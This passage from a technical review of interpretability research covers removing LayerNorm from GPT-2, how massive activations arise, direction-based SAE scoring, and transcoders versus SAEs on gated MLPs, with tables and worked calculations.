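4. Replace the final LayerNorm before the output scores.
5. Remove the special cases. First tokens and end-of-text tokens have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so until this point they have a constant of their own.

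Fine-tuning took 1,200 steps of about 490,000 tokens each. The final loss on OpenWebText was 3.000 nats, compared with 2.966 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. An early version of their procedure worked only on the small model. To stabilize the larger models, they added an auxiliary loss that penalizes differences between tokens in the standard deviation at the final LayerNorm.

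| Model | Steps | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The losses are in nats on held-out OpenWebText. The models without LayerNorm beat the originals here only because they had extra training on this kind of text, so the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned copies that keep LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL raises the loss by 0.03 compared with its fine-tuned copy, which Baroni and colleagues give as their main result. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference.

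The XL model without LayerNorm can fail badly on unfamiliar text. On the Pile, a more varied collection, its mean loss was 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original. A tiny number of sequences caused the difference, and the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). When Baroni and colleagues left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the mean loss fell to 2.40, again within 0.03 of the original. A plausible explanation is that the final LayerNorm limits how large the output scores can get, while the division by a constant that replaces it does not.

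### Direct logit attribution and attribution patching

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to a token's output score. The exact contribution is the change in the score when the component's output is subtracted from the final residual stream. Subtracting it also changes the stream's length, and therefore the number that the final normalization divides by, but direct logit attribution keeps the original divisor.

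Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4), an attention head wrote (3, 0) into it, and a token's score is the second coordinate after RMSNorm. The score is $4\sqrt2/5\approx1.13$ with the head and $4\sqrt2/4\approx1.41$ without it. The head lowers the score by 0.28, but direct logit attribution gives it a contribution of zero because it wrote nothing to the second coordinate.

Baroni and colleagues found that this method's average error in GPT-2 small was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It was 58% in the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm and 0% in the one without. The 0% follows mathematically, because a constant divisor doesn't depend on the head.

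By the same algebra, an SAE error $e$ in the stream of a FakeLN model shifts the next block's input by exactly $(e-\bar e)\odot g/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar e$ is the mean of the error's coordinates. This shift no longer depends on the token's activation. A reconstruction that is 10% too short therefore now changes the next block's input, and errors on long activations are no longer scaled down more than errors on short ones. FVU also counts a squared error equally on every token, so it should predict the damage to the next block more closely in these models than in ordinary GPT-2.

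Results for attribution patching suggest that predicting the damage at the model's output is a separate problem. Activation patching replaces an activation in one prompt with the one from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from a gradient, which takes far less computation but is accurate only if the model responds almost linearly. Many researchers suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error, because the gradient through LayerNorm is zero along the direction of the activation itself.

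Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing LayerNorm did not help, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Most of the error must therefore come from other nonlinear parts, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions. The test covers only one task, and patching between prompts changes activations differently from an SAE error. But the result fits the earlier argument that normalization alone is unlikely to explain why later layers respond so unevenly to errors of different sizes.

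LayerNorm can also let a model regulate its confidence through the length of the stream. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feedforward block have large output weights but affect all the output scores about equally. They can lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream, which makes the final LayerNorm shrink every score. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest of these neurons at their average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average output entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. In a model with LayerNorm, an SAE error can therefore change the model's confidence even if its direction barely affects the relative scores.

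### The missing SAE comparison

Baroni and colleagues released the models with and without LayerNorm. Training the same SAE on each version would be the most direct test of whether normalization affects fidelity, because the versions share their blocks, size and original training data. They evaluated two interpretability methods on these models, direct logit attribution and attribution patching, neither of which measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations.

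Total FVU will probably be misleading in this test. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's activation grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer, much like the other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without it. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, and that nearly all of that share came from the first token. Removing LayerNorm should therefore shrink the denominator of total FVU and raise FVU, even if the SAE does just as well on every other token. Content FVU and loss increase would be more informative.

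The fine-tuned copies with LayerNorm control well for the extra training but not for the auxiliary loss, which they did not have. A second control with both LayerNorm and the auxiliary loss would show whether a difference in fidelity came from removing LayerNorm's division or from more even activation lengths.

### How massive activations arise

GPT-2 lost its massive activation when LayerNorm was removed, which suggests that the two are connected. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection in Llama and Qwen models, which use pre-norm with RMSNorm. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block reduces to a fixed linear map for that token, and the early blocks turn almost any token in first position toward the same direction. In the seven models they tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced a massive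 activation when placed first. Periods and line breaks can produce massive activations in a similar way because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

An early feedforward block then amplifies this direction. In Llama 2 7B, it is the second layer's feedforward block. For these tokens the SiLU gate passes its input on almost unchanged, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the normalized input $h$. In the few coordinates that become massive, one direction dominates:

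$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ is a unit vector shared by all these coordinates, $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The second form follows because $h$ has length $\sqrt d$ after normalization. In a model of width 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$ gets $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, and one with a cosine of 0.05 gets about $10\,\lambda_k$. Because all the coordinates share $s$, they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

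The hidden units that produce massive activations have nearly parallel gate and up vectors, so the product of the two projections is close to a square. This is unusual, as Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors are close to perpendicular in most gated units. Massive activations don't require gating, though, since Sun and colleagues also found them in a model they trained with plain GELU blocks.

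Under pre-norm, the large values stay in the stream until one or more late blocks add values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they last from the seventh of 36 layers to the last two. Between those layers, normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates of tokens with massive activations almost to zero, so these tokens become nearly the same vector. Attention heads can use this nearly constant vector to form an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks are therefore a use of massive activations rather than their cause.

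GPT-2 may not follow this route exactly. Baroni and colleagues attribute the largest growth in GPT-2 Medium's first token to attention in layer 3. If GPT-2 small is similar, that could help explain why Delisle and Tan saw so little effect when they removed the PC1 component from the output of its early feedforward blocks.

### Training with other kinds of normalization

Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style 7B model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one setting changed at a time. They measured how each change affected perplexity, how common attention sinks were, and the size of the largest activation.

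| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output norm, with input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

DynamicTanh replaces each normalization with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to every coordinate separately. It limits large values without dividing the other coordinates by the vector's length. All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest activation without increasing perplexity, but attention sinks remained common. In GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the first token's activation vector was likewise no longer unusually long, but the share of heads with a sink at that token fell only from 55% to 45%.

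This is the best evidence so far that sandwich norm can lower a model's PC1 share, as it seems to in Gemma 2. The effect on variance is large because variance depends on the square of distance. In the earlier example with one outlier per 100 tokens, the outlier direction held 92% of the variance. If sandwich norm shortened the outlier's distance by the factor in the table, from 1,000 units to about 136, that share would drop to 17%. This assumes the ordinary tokens stay the same, but the experiment did not measure whether they do.

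The table does not give a rule for released models. Gemma 2 2B uses sandwich norm and still has a PC1 share of about 78% when all tokens are included. Qwen3 combines QK-norm with ordinary pre-norm and has massive activations at almost every first token, so QK-norm alone does not prevent them. The configuration in the third row also uses QK-norm, but it removes the input norm from the rest of the block.

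Training choices also had large effects with the architecture held fixed. In the pre-norm model, the largest activation was 1,447 with a quarter of the baseline learning rate, 1,848 with twice the training tokens, and 12,275 without weight decay. It reached 38,470 when Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096. The largest activations of two models with identical configuration files can thus differ by a factor of more than 20. Keeping pre-norm but adding to each attention head a gate that depends on the current activation reduced the largest activation to 186.

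Although none of these measurements is an SAE score, they make it likely that changing the normalization would change total FVU by changing its denominator. It is much less clear whether content FVU would change. Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass removed most of the gap between Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B without changing either model.

### Scoring features by direction

If later blocks read only normalized activations, an SAE might do better to ignore their length too. An ordinary encoder scores a feature with an inner product, $w_i\cdot x=\lVert w_i\rVert\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w_i)$, so every score grows with the length of the activation. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this with

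$$s_i(x)=e^b\,\lVert x_c\rVert^a\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i},\qquad x_c=x-b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The SAE learns the scale $b$ and the exponent $a$. When $a=1$, the score is an inner product with encoder rows of equal length, and when $a=0$, it depends only on the input's direction. In a second version, each feature has its own exponent and scale.

The exponent matters most with BatchTopK, the selection rule used in the main experiments. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so a long activation can displace scores from other tokens. Suppose one token has length 400 and a cosine of 0.2 with some feature, and another has length 60 and a cosine of 0.8. The inner-product scores are 80 and 48, so the poorer match ranks higher. With $a=0.26$ and $b=0$, the scores are about 0.95 and 2.3, so the better match ranks higher.

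#### The swap test

Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts in Qwen3-8B, to show that the model itself relies on direction. They then measured the KL divergence of the output from the original. At layer 18, swapping directions produced 219 times as much divergence as swapping lengths. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across the three layers they tested.

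These ratios compare changes of very different sizes. Two random activations usually point in different directions, but their lengths may be similar. If their cosine is 0.3 and their lengths differ by 25%, swapping directions moves an activation by about 118% of its length, while swapping lengths moves it by 25%. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so even a model equally sensitive to both would show a ratio of about 22. In another test from the same paper, a random direction did only 3.5 times as much damage as multiplying the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5 at layer 18, and 2.2 times as much at layer 9. Direction clearly matters more, but length also matters because, under pre-norm, it determines how much weight the old contents of the stream have relative to what later blocks add.

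#### Equal fidelity, different features

The autoencoders in the main comparison had 65,536 features, with an average of 80 active, and were trained on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B over 500 million tokens. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best identifies a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurate that feature is.

| | Inner product | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per feature |
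|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (1 − FVU) | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Explained variance, longest quarter of activations | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

Matching the SAE to the normalization raised probing accuracy by 14.6 percentage points but did not improve overall fidelity. The SAEs' scores for preserving the model's loss were also almost equal, at 0.991 to 0.993. In a further test, Naihin and Stambler changed only the scoring rule of trained SAEs. Switching an SAE from the inner-product score to the cosine score raised its probing accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3% but lowered its explained variance from 0.71 to 0.60. The scoring rule determines which features the SAE selects, but the decoder reconstructs well only with the rule it was trained on.

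Cosine scoring improved fidelity when many features would otherwise have died. Without an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, an inner-product SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B had 69% dead features and an explained variance of 0.696. The cosine version had no dead features and an explained variance of 0.747. This advantage largely disappears with the auxiliary loss, which most SAE recipes include.

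The probing gain is uneven. Much of it comes from two datasets, on telling languages apart and recognizing programming languages, and without them the gain is 9.1 points. On sentiment, the per-feature cosine SAE did worse than the standard one. The baseline also varied, with the inner-product SAE scoring 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1% in three experiments that had nominally the same layer, width, L0 and budget of 50 million tokens. The cosine SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

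Naihin and Stambler also present the low exponents as evidence that training selects against length. But they started every exponent at zero, so training raised them. At layer 27, the average exponent per feature was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. No feature exceeded 0.5, but the average might have kept rising with more training.

#### The longest activations

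The −184 in the table is for the inner-product SAE, whose reconstructions of the longest quarter of activations were 9.5 times as long as the originals. The cosine SAEs did not have this problem. An SAE trained by the *SAEBench* team, rather than by Naihin and Stambler, did almost as badly, at −136.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall explained variance of 0.77. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the activation, its squared error is at least $8.5^2\approx72$ times the activation's squared length. Errors of that size on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations would make the overall FVU at least 18, not 0.23. Naihin and Stambler point to the small variance within this quarter, but that affects only the quarter's own score. The overall and per-quarter figures probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

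Massive activations are a likely cause of the failure. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the same layer of the same model fail similarly on the few extreme tokens that the Qwen Team left out of training. The features that only the inner-product SAE learned were active mostly on activations with large norms, which averaged 9,689, or 48 times the average for all sampled tokens. An ordinary quarter of the text wouldn't contain many activations that large.

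If so, the benefit of cosine scoring should depend on how extreme a model's activations are. Gemma 2 2B, which uses sandwich norm, gained only 3.4 points in sparse probing. Naihin and Stambler attribute the small gain to the model's width of 2,304. But with the same expansion factor of 4, Qwen3-1.7B gained 6.1 points at a width of 2,048, and Qwen3-4B gained 11.2 at 2,560, so width alone doesn't explain why Gemma gained less than both. Smaller massive activations would explain it, but Gemma also differs from Qwen in its training and in several other ways.

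### Does the gain fade with LayerNorm?

Naihin and Stambler report that cosine scoring loses its advantage in the deep layers of three LayerNorm models, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Their figures come mostly from a diagnostic test on the features of a standard SAE. For each feature, they removed its direction from the activations, measured the resulting KL divergence, and checked whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted that divergence across tokens.

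| Subject model | Normalization | Features for which cosine predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 44% at layer 9, 65% at layer 18, 78% at layer 27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LayerNorm | 100% at layer 8, 40% at layer 24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 83–90% in shallow layers, 50–70% in deep ones |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | 90–100% in shallow layers, 40–47% in deep ones |

They say that the probing advantage also disappears in these deep layers, but give no figures. The cosine SAE kept its advantage in reconstruction, with explained variance 0.8 to 5.0 percentage points higher on Pythia-2.8B, 1.8 to 3.3 points higher on Pythia-6.9B, and 5.0 points higher at layer 24 of Falcon-7B.

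They suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction lets some information about length reach the blocks, which RMSNorm would erase. They call this untested, and the algebra contradicts it, because LayerNorm is as insensitive to rescaling as RMSNorm. The folding that Heimersheim describes gives a stronger argument. If we subtract the coordinate mean from every embedding and every block's output in advance, the stream always has mean zero, and LayerNorm does exactly what RMSNorm does. Pythia can therefore be rewritten as an RMSNorm model with the same predictions, so its blocks can't receive any information about length that an RMSNorm model's blocks couldn't.

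Mean subtraction could still matter in a narrower way, because the cosine score divides by the full length of $x_c$. That length includes any part along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which LayerNorm removes. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (3, 1, 3, 1) are identical after LayerNorm, but the second is more than twice as long, and its cosine with a feature direction such as (1, −1, 1, −1) is 0.45 instead of 1. If deep activations in Pythia varied a lot along the equal-coordinate direction, the cosine score would work less well. Experimenters could check this by subtracting the coordinate mean before computing the cosine.

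Several other differences could produce the same fade:

- The Pythia and Falcon SAEs saw 5 million tokens, compared with 50 million or more in the main Qwen experiments.
- Pythia and, by its usual description, Falcon-7B have plain MLPs and run attention and MLP in parallel.
- Activation lengths may vary less in the deep layers of these models. When all activations are equally long, the cosine and the inner product rank tokens identically. In Delisle and Tan's measurements of Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share was far lower in the last layer than in the middle one, whereas layer 27 of Qwen3-8B is still among the layers with massive activations.

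The third possibility fits the diagnostic well. When Naihin and Stambler compared only tokens with activations of similar length in Qwen3-8B, cosine predicted better than the inner product for 40–70% of features, down from 80–87% over all tokens. But the third possibility explains a fall to about 50% more easily than a fall to 40%. Removing a feature's direction changes the activation by exactly the inner product, which gives the inner product an advantage in this test and may explain the fall below 50%.

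Comparing GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm could help explain why cosine scoring helps. It may help because ordinary blocks ignore the length of each activation, or because a few very long activations otherwise dominate training. Under either explanation, its advantage should shrink in GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where FakeLN passes length on to the blocks and the very long activations are gone. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by multiplying some of the activations by a large constant before training the SAE and dividing their reconstructions by it afterwards. This would let long activations dominate training again without changing what the blocks receive.

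## Evidence on gated MLPs from SAEs, transcoders and altered models

Most of the evidence on gated MLPs comes from transcoders rather than SAEs. Transcoders predict a feedforward block's output from its input. The first two results conflict. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on three models with plain MLPs. Later that year, Lieberum and colleagues found transcoders worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which has gated MLPs.

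Both teams replaced an MLP's output with either a transcoder's prediction or an SAE's reconstruction and compared the loss increase at equal L0, but their studies otherwise had little in common.

| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
| MLP | plain | gated, GeGLU |
| Normalization | LayerNorm, pre-norm | RMSNorm, sandwich norm |
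| Features per dimension | 32 | 7.1 |
| Sparsity | ReLU with a penalty on feature size | JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 |
| Training tokens | 60 million | 4 billion |
| Source of the settings | sweep on transcoders | SAE recipe |
| Lower loss increase | transcoders, or equal | SAEs |

Both results are shown as plotted curves. Dunefsky and colleagues write that the transcoders' lead seemed to widen on the larger models. They give exact figures for only one pair of transcoder and SAE, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and that SAE was trained on the MLP's input instead of its output. The model's loss was 3.35 nats with the transcoder (L0 of 44) and 3.36 nats with the SAE (L0 of 48).

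### Possible explanations of the conflict

Lieberum and colleagues list four possible reasons for the reversal:

- Transcoders may not scale to larger models or modern architectures as well as SAEs do. Gated MLPs are their example of a modern component.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- Their transcoders, or the SAEs in the earlier study, may contain an implementation error.
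- Other training details may favor SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead features.

The table supports the last of these. In each study, the training settings came from the method that performed better. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate using transcoders, then used it for SAEs too. They acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings. Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders the same way as their SAEs, except for two changes needed because a transcoder's input and output are in different spaces.

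We also can't tell from the difference between two methods which of them changed. Suppose that on a plain MLP the loss increase is 0.10 nats with an SAE and 0.09 with a transcoder, and that on a gated MLP it is 0.05 with an SAE and 0.07 with a transcoder. The transcoder is better than the SAE on the plain MLP and worse on the gated one, even though its own loss increase is smaller on the gated one.

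Sandwich norm, which isn't on the list, is another candidate. If the transcoders in *Gemma Scope* have the same target as its feedforward SAEs, the output of the second normalization, they must approximate this normalization as well as the MLP. Suppose a hidden unit contributes 3 to the raw output on two tokens, and the raw output has length 5 on the first token and 50 on the second. After normalization, the unit's contribution is ten times smaller on the second token. A transcoder would have to compute this factor from the block's input, whereas an SAE receives the contribution already rescaled. The models that Dunefsky and colleagues used have no second normalization.

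### Later transcoders on gated models

Training SAEs and transcoders with one recipe on both plain and gated models would distinguish between these explanations. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) did this for transcoders, training TopK transcoders on GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and the gated Llama 3.2 3B, each with 32 features per dimension and 480 million tokens. They compared these transcoders with two other MLP replacements but not with SAEs, so the study can't settle the conflict.

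One of the replacements is a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the block's input:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+W_{\text{skip}}x+b.$$

The skip connection can reproduce any part of the block that is linear in $x$. For example, if a gated unit's gate input stays near 4, the unit's output is about 3.9 times its second projection, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ can reproduce it without using a feature. When both projections vary, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can't represent their product, so the sparse features still have to approximate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an FVU of 0.15 for a released skip transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,000 features and about 32 active. That is respectable for a gated MLP, but they give no matching figure for an SAE or a plain MLP.

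The other replacement is Oldfield and colleagues' own design, a Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It keeps a dense hidden layer $h(x)$ of the same type as the original MLP's, gated where the original is gated, and multiplies the layer's output coordinate by coordinate with a sparse combination of learned vectors:

$$\hat y=(C^\top a)\odot(D^\top h(x)).$$

Only $K$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. With the same $K$ and number of parameters, MxDs kept the loss closer to the original model's than either kind of transcoder did in all four models. Three of the four have plain MLPs, so transcoders can be improved on with or without gating. However, the comparison gives MxDs an advantage because $K$ doesn't count the units in the dense hidden layer, which number 8,192 in Llama 3.2 3B.

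Shabalin and Piotrowski report that at similar L0, transcoders on Gemma 3 cause a higher KL divergence from the original model's predictions than those on Llama and Qwen. They attribute this to Gemma's normalization after the MLP. All three families have gated MLPs, so gating can't explain the difference. Different teams trained the transcoders, so differences in training could also be the cause. Either way, the 2024 result on Gemma 2 2B is only weak evidence against using transcoders on gated MLPs in general.

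### Pruned units against transcoders

The hidden units of a gated MLP can also serve as features, without training a new dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these units with transcoders. They split each unit into two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two signs correspond to different input directions. On each token, they kept the $k$ activations with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. With $k=64$, a layer of Gemma 3 4B uses 64 of its 20,480 signed units per token. The layer's output is then a sparse sum of fixed vectors, as in a transcoder.

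Without any correction, this worked badly on Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the second normalization is the cause, and a small calculation shows how it could raise the error this much. Suppose pruning leaves only the projection of the full output onto a direction that has a cosine of 0.4 with it. The squared error is then $1-0.4^2=0.84$ times the output's squared length. The second normalization stretches the shortened vector back to full length, which raises the squared error to $2-2\times0.4=1.2$ times the output's squared length.

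They then trained small corrections for 10,000 steps, leaving the choice of units unchanged:

| Correction | What it adds to the pruned MLP |
|---|---|
| Linear map | a $d\times d$ matrix and a bias, applied to the output |
| Linear map and skip | also a linear map from the block's input |
| Linear map, skip and rank-1 terms | also a learned rank-1 contribution for each active signed unit |

In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the pruned units with the linear map alone had lower KL divergence but higher FVU than transcoders at equal L0. Adding the skip connection closed at least part of the FVU gap but did not improve KL divergence.

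Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior. This may include features that detect short phrases. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the feature that best identified each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for the MLP's own units.

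The KL comparison is uneven, though, because the corrections were trained to reduce KL as well as FVU, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such training for the transcoders. Fine-tuning the transcoders on KL for the same number of steps would show how much of the advantage comes from the units themselves.

### Transcoder features that match single units

Many transcoder features are copies of the MLP's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same signed unit. They counted these features in 13 released transcoders, each from a layer two-thirds of the way through its model.

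| Subject model | Transcoder width | L0 | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262K | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262K | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262K | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 164K | 19 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 164K | 56 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 52 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131K | 53 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

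In most of these transcoders, neuron features make up a small part of the dictionary but account for more than half of all activations. They are rare in early layers and become common around the middle of the model.

Neuron features also match the MLP's response to small input changes better than a transcoder's other features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B with the MLP's own. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3 for the full transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. The algebra of gated units would suggest a poor match, because an active gated unit's slope varies with the input and an active ReLU feature's doesn't. But all the models studied have gated MLPs, so the study can't show whether transcoders trained on plain MLPs would match better.

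The share of neuron features depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. At the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 63.8% of activations in the released transcoder but only 13–25% in TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, for which they used a slightly stricter threshold of 0.7. Starting the encoder from the directions of the MLP's units had an even larger effect, raising the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%. Training still reached the same loss, and did so faster. Two equally accurate transcoders can therefore differ greatly in how many of their features are near-copies of MLP units.

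Widening the dictionary added few features that a second training run would reproduce. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised that number to only 22,000, not far above the layer's 20,480 signed units. Most of the extra width therefore goes to features that depend on the seed. These may still lower FVU, but they provide little evidence of how the gated MLP computes its output.

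### A model with known features

In an ordinary MLP, nobody knows the true features, so a low error doesn't prove that a transcoder or an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which they are known. It has five layers and a width of 256, and its training text is a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 hidden units, of which only the 8 most active keep their values on each token:

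$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

The output is always a positively weighted sum of at most 8 columns of $V_{\text{out}}$. SAEs and transcoders are designed to find this kind of structure. The units are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of what activates a unit, a language model predicted whether the unit was active on new examples with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for units in a dense model of equal loss.

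Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active. For each true column of $V_{\text{out}}$, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over the columns.

| | Normalized squared error | Similarity to true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

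The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower. It was also lower with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, each tested with three seeds.

Korznikov and colleagues find this surprising, because an SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to predict it. They point out that the SAE could have used the true columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ as its decoder. But the SAE also needs an encoder that can identify from the output which units were active. A transcoder can always identify them correctly by copying $V_{\text{in}}$, but an SAE may not be able to, because 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions overlap.

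As a rough calculation, suppose the output directions are random unit vectors, seven units are active with strength 1 and an eighth with strength 0.3. An encoder that takes the dot product with each true direction gives the eighth unit a score of about 0.3. The inactive units' scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7.09/256}\approx0.17$, so nearly 300 of them score above 0.3, and the TopK rule would usually miss the eighth unit. A trained encoder can do better than plain dot products, but the directions still overlap. The transcoder keeps this advantage at the other sparsity settings tested, because $V_{\text{in}}$ remains a good encoder for it.

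Two results from the testbed are relevant to ordinary models. First, an SAE can reconstruct 96% of the variance without finding the true features, even when the output really is a sparse sum. Second, transcoders also outperform SAEs on this model, which combines RMSNorm with a plain MLP, unlike the usual model families. RMSNorm alone is therefore unlikely to be why transcoders do worse than SAEs on Gemma 2.

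The Sparse Transformer can't be used to study the effect of gating, because its MLPs are ungated. Ordinary MLPs are also dense, so a transcoder can't reproduce them exactly by copying a few units per token. In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 units, which is closer to an ordinary MLP, to imitate the sparse one. It reached a normalized error of 0.078, and a typical unit mixed about 150 of the original ones. Training SAEs and transcoders on this dense block would be a more realistic test. To study gating, an experimenter could train a second Sparse Transformer with gated units on the same text and compare the two.

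### Changing the gate in TinyLlama

Fine-tuning can change the gate in an existing model, much as Heimersheim used it to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small model with the Llama architecture, towards a bilinear MLP, which keeps the product of two projections but drops the gate function. The change is plausible because they report that bilinear MLPs reach the same loss as gated ones for equal training time, and a marginally worse loss for equal data.

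Such a change could be made gradually by lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in the function $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which equals SiLU when $\beta=1$ and the linear function $z/2$ when $\beta=0$. The factor of one half can move into the next matrix.

The main effect is on negative gate inputs. With a gate input of −5 and a second projection of 1, a SwiGLU unit outputs about −0.03 and a bilinear unit outputs −5. This has different consequences for the two kinds of dictionary:

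- A transcoder would need more features. A bilinear unit is strongly active for negative gate inputs as well as positive ones, so it takes four ReLU features instead of two to cover every case.
- An SAE on the output would still have to recover one coefficient per unit, but the coefficients would be less sparse. For independent standard normal projections, a ReLU gate (a rough stand-in for SiLU) gives a kurtosis of 18, twice that of the plain product.

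Both kinds of dictionary could therefore do worse after the change, which would be evidence that the gate function makes activations easier to encode. That result would not show how a gated MLP compares with a plain one, because the bilinear MLP still multiplies two projections.

Pearce and colleagues use SAEs to trace how a bilinear MLP builds output features from input features. One example is a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not". Measuring the gate's effect on fidelity would instead require training SAEs and transcoders with the same recipes on TinyLlama before and after SiLU is removed, and on a control model that keeps SiLU and gets the same amount of fine-tuning.

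### SAEs on the outputs of gated blocks

Much less is known about SAEs than about transcoders. In Gemma 2, SAEs trained on feedforward outputs explained about as much variance as SAEs trained at other sites, but in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B they explained less. Both models have gated MLPs, so gating alone can't account for the difference between them.

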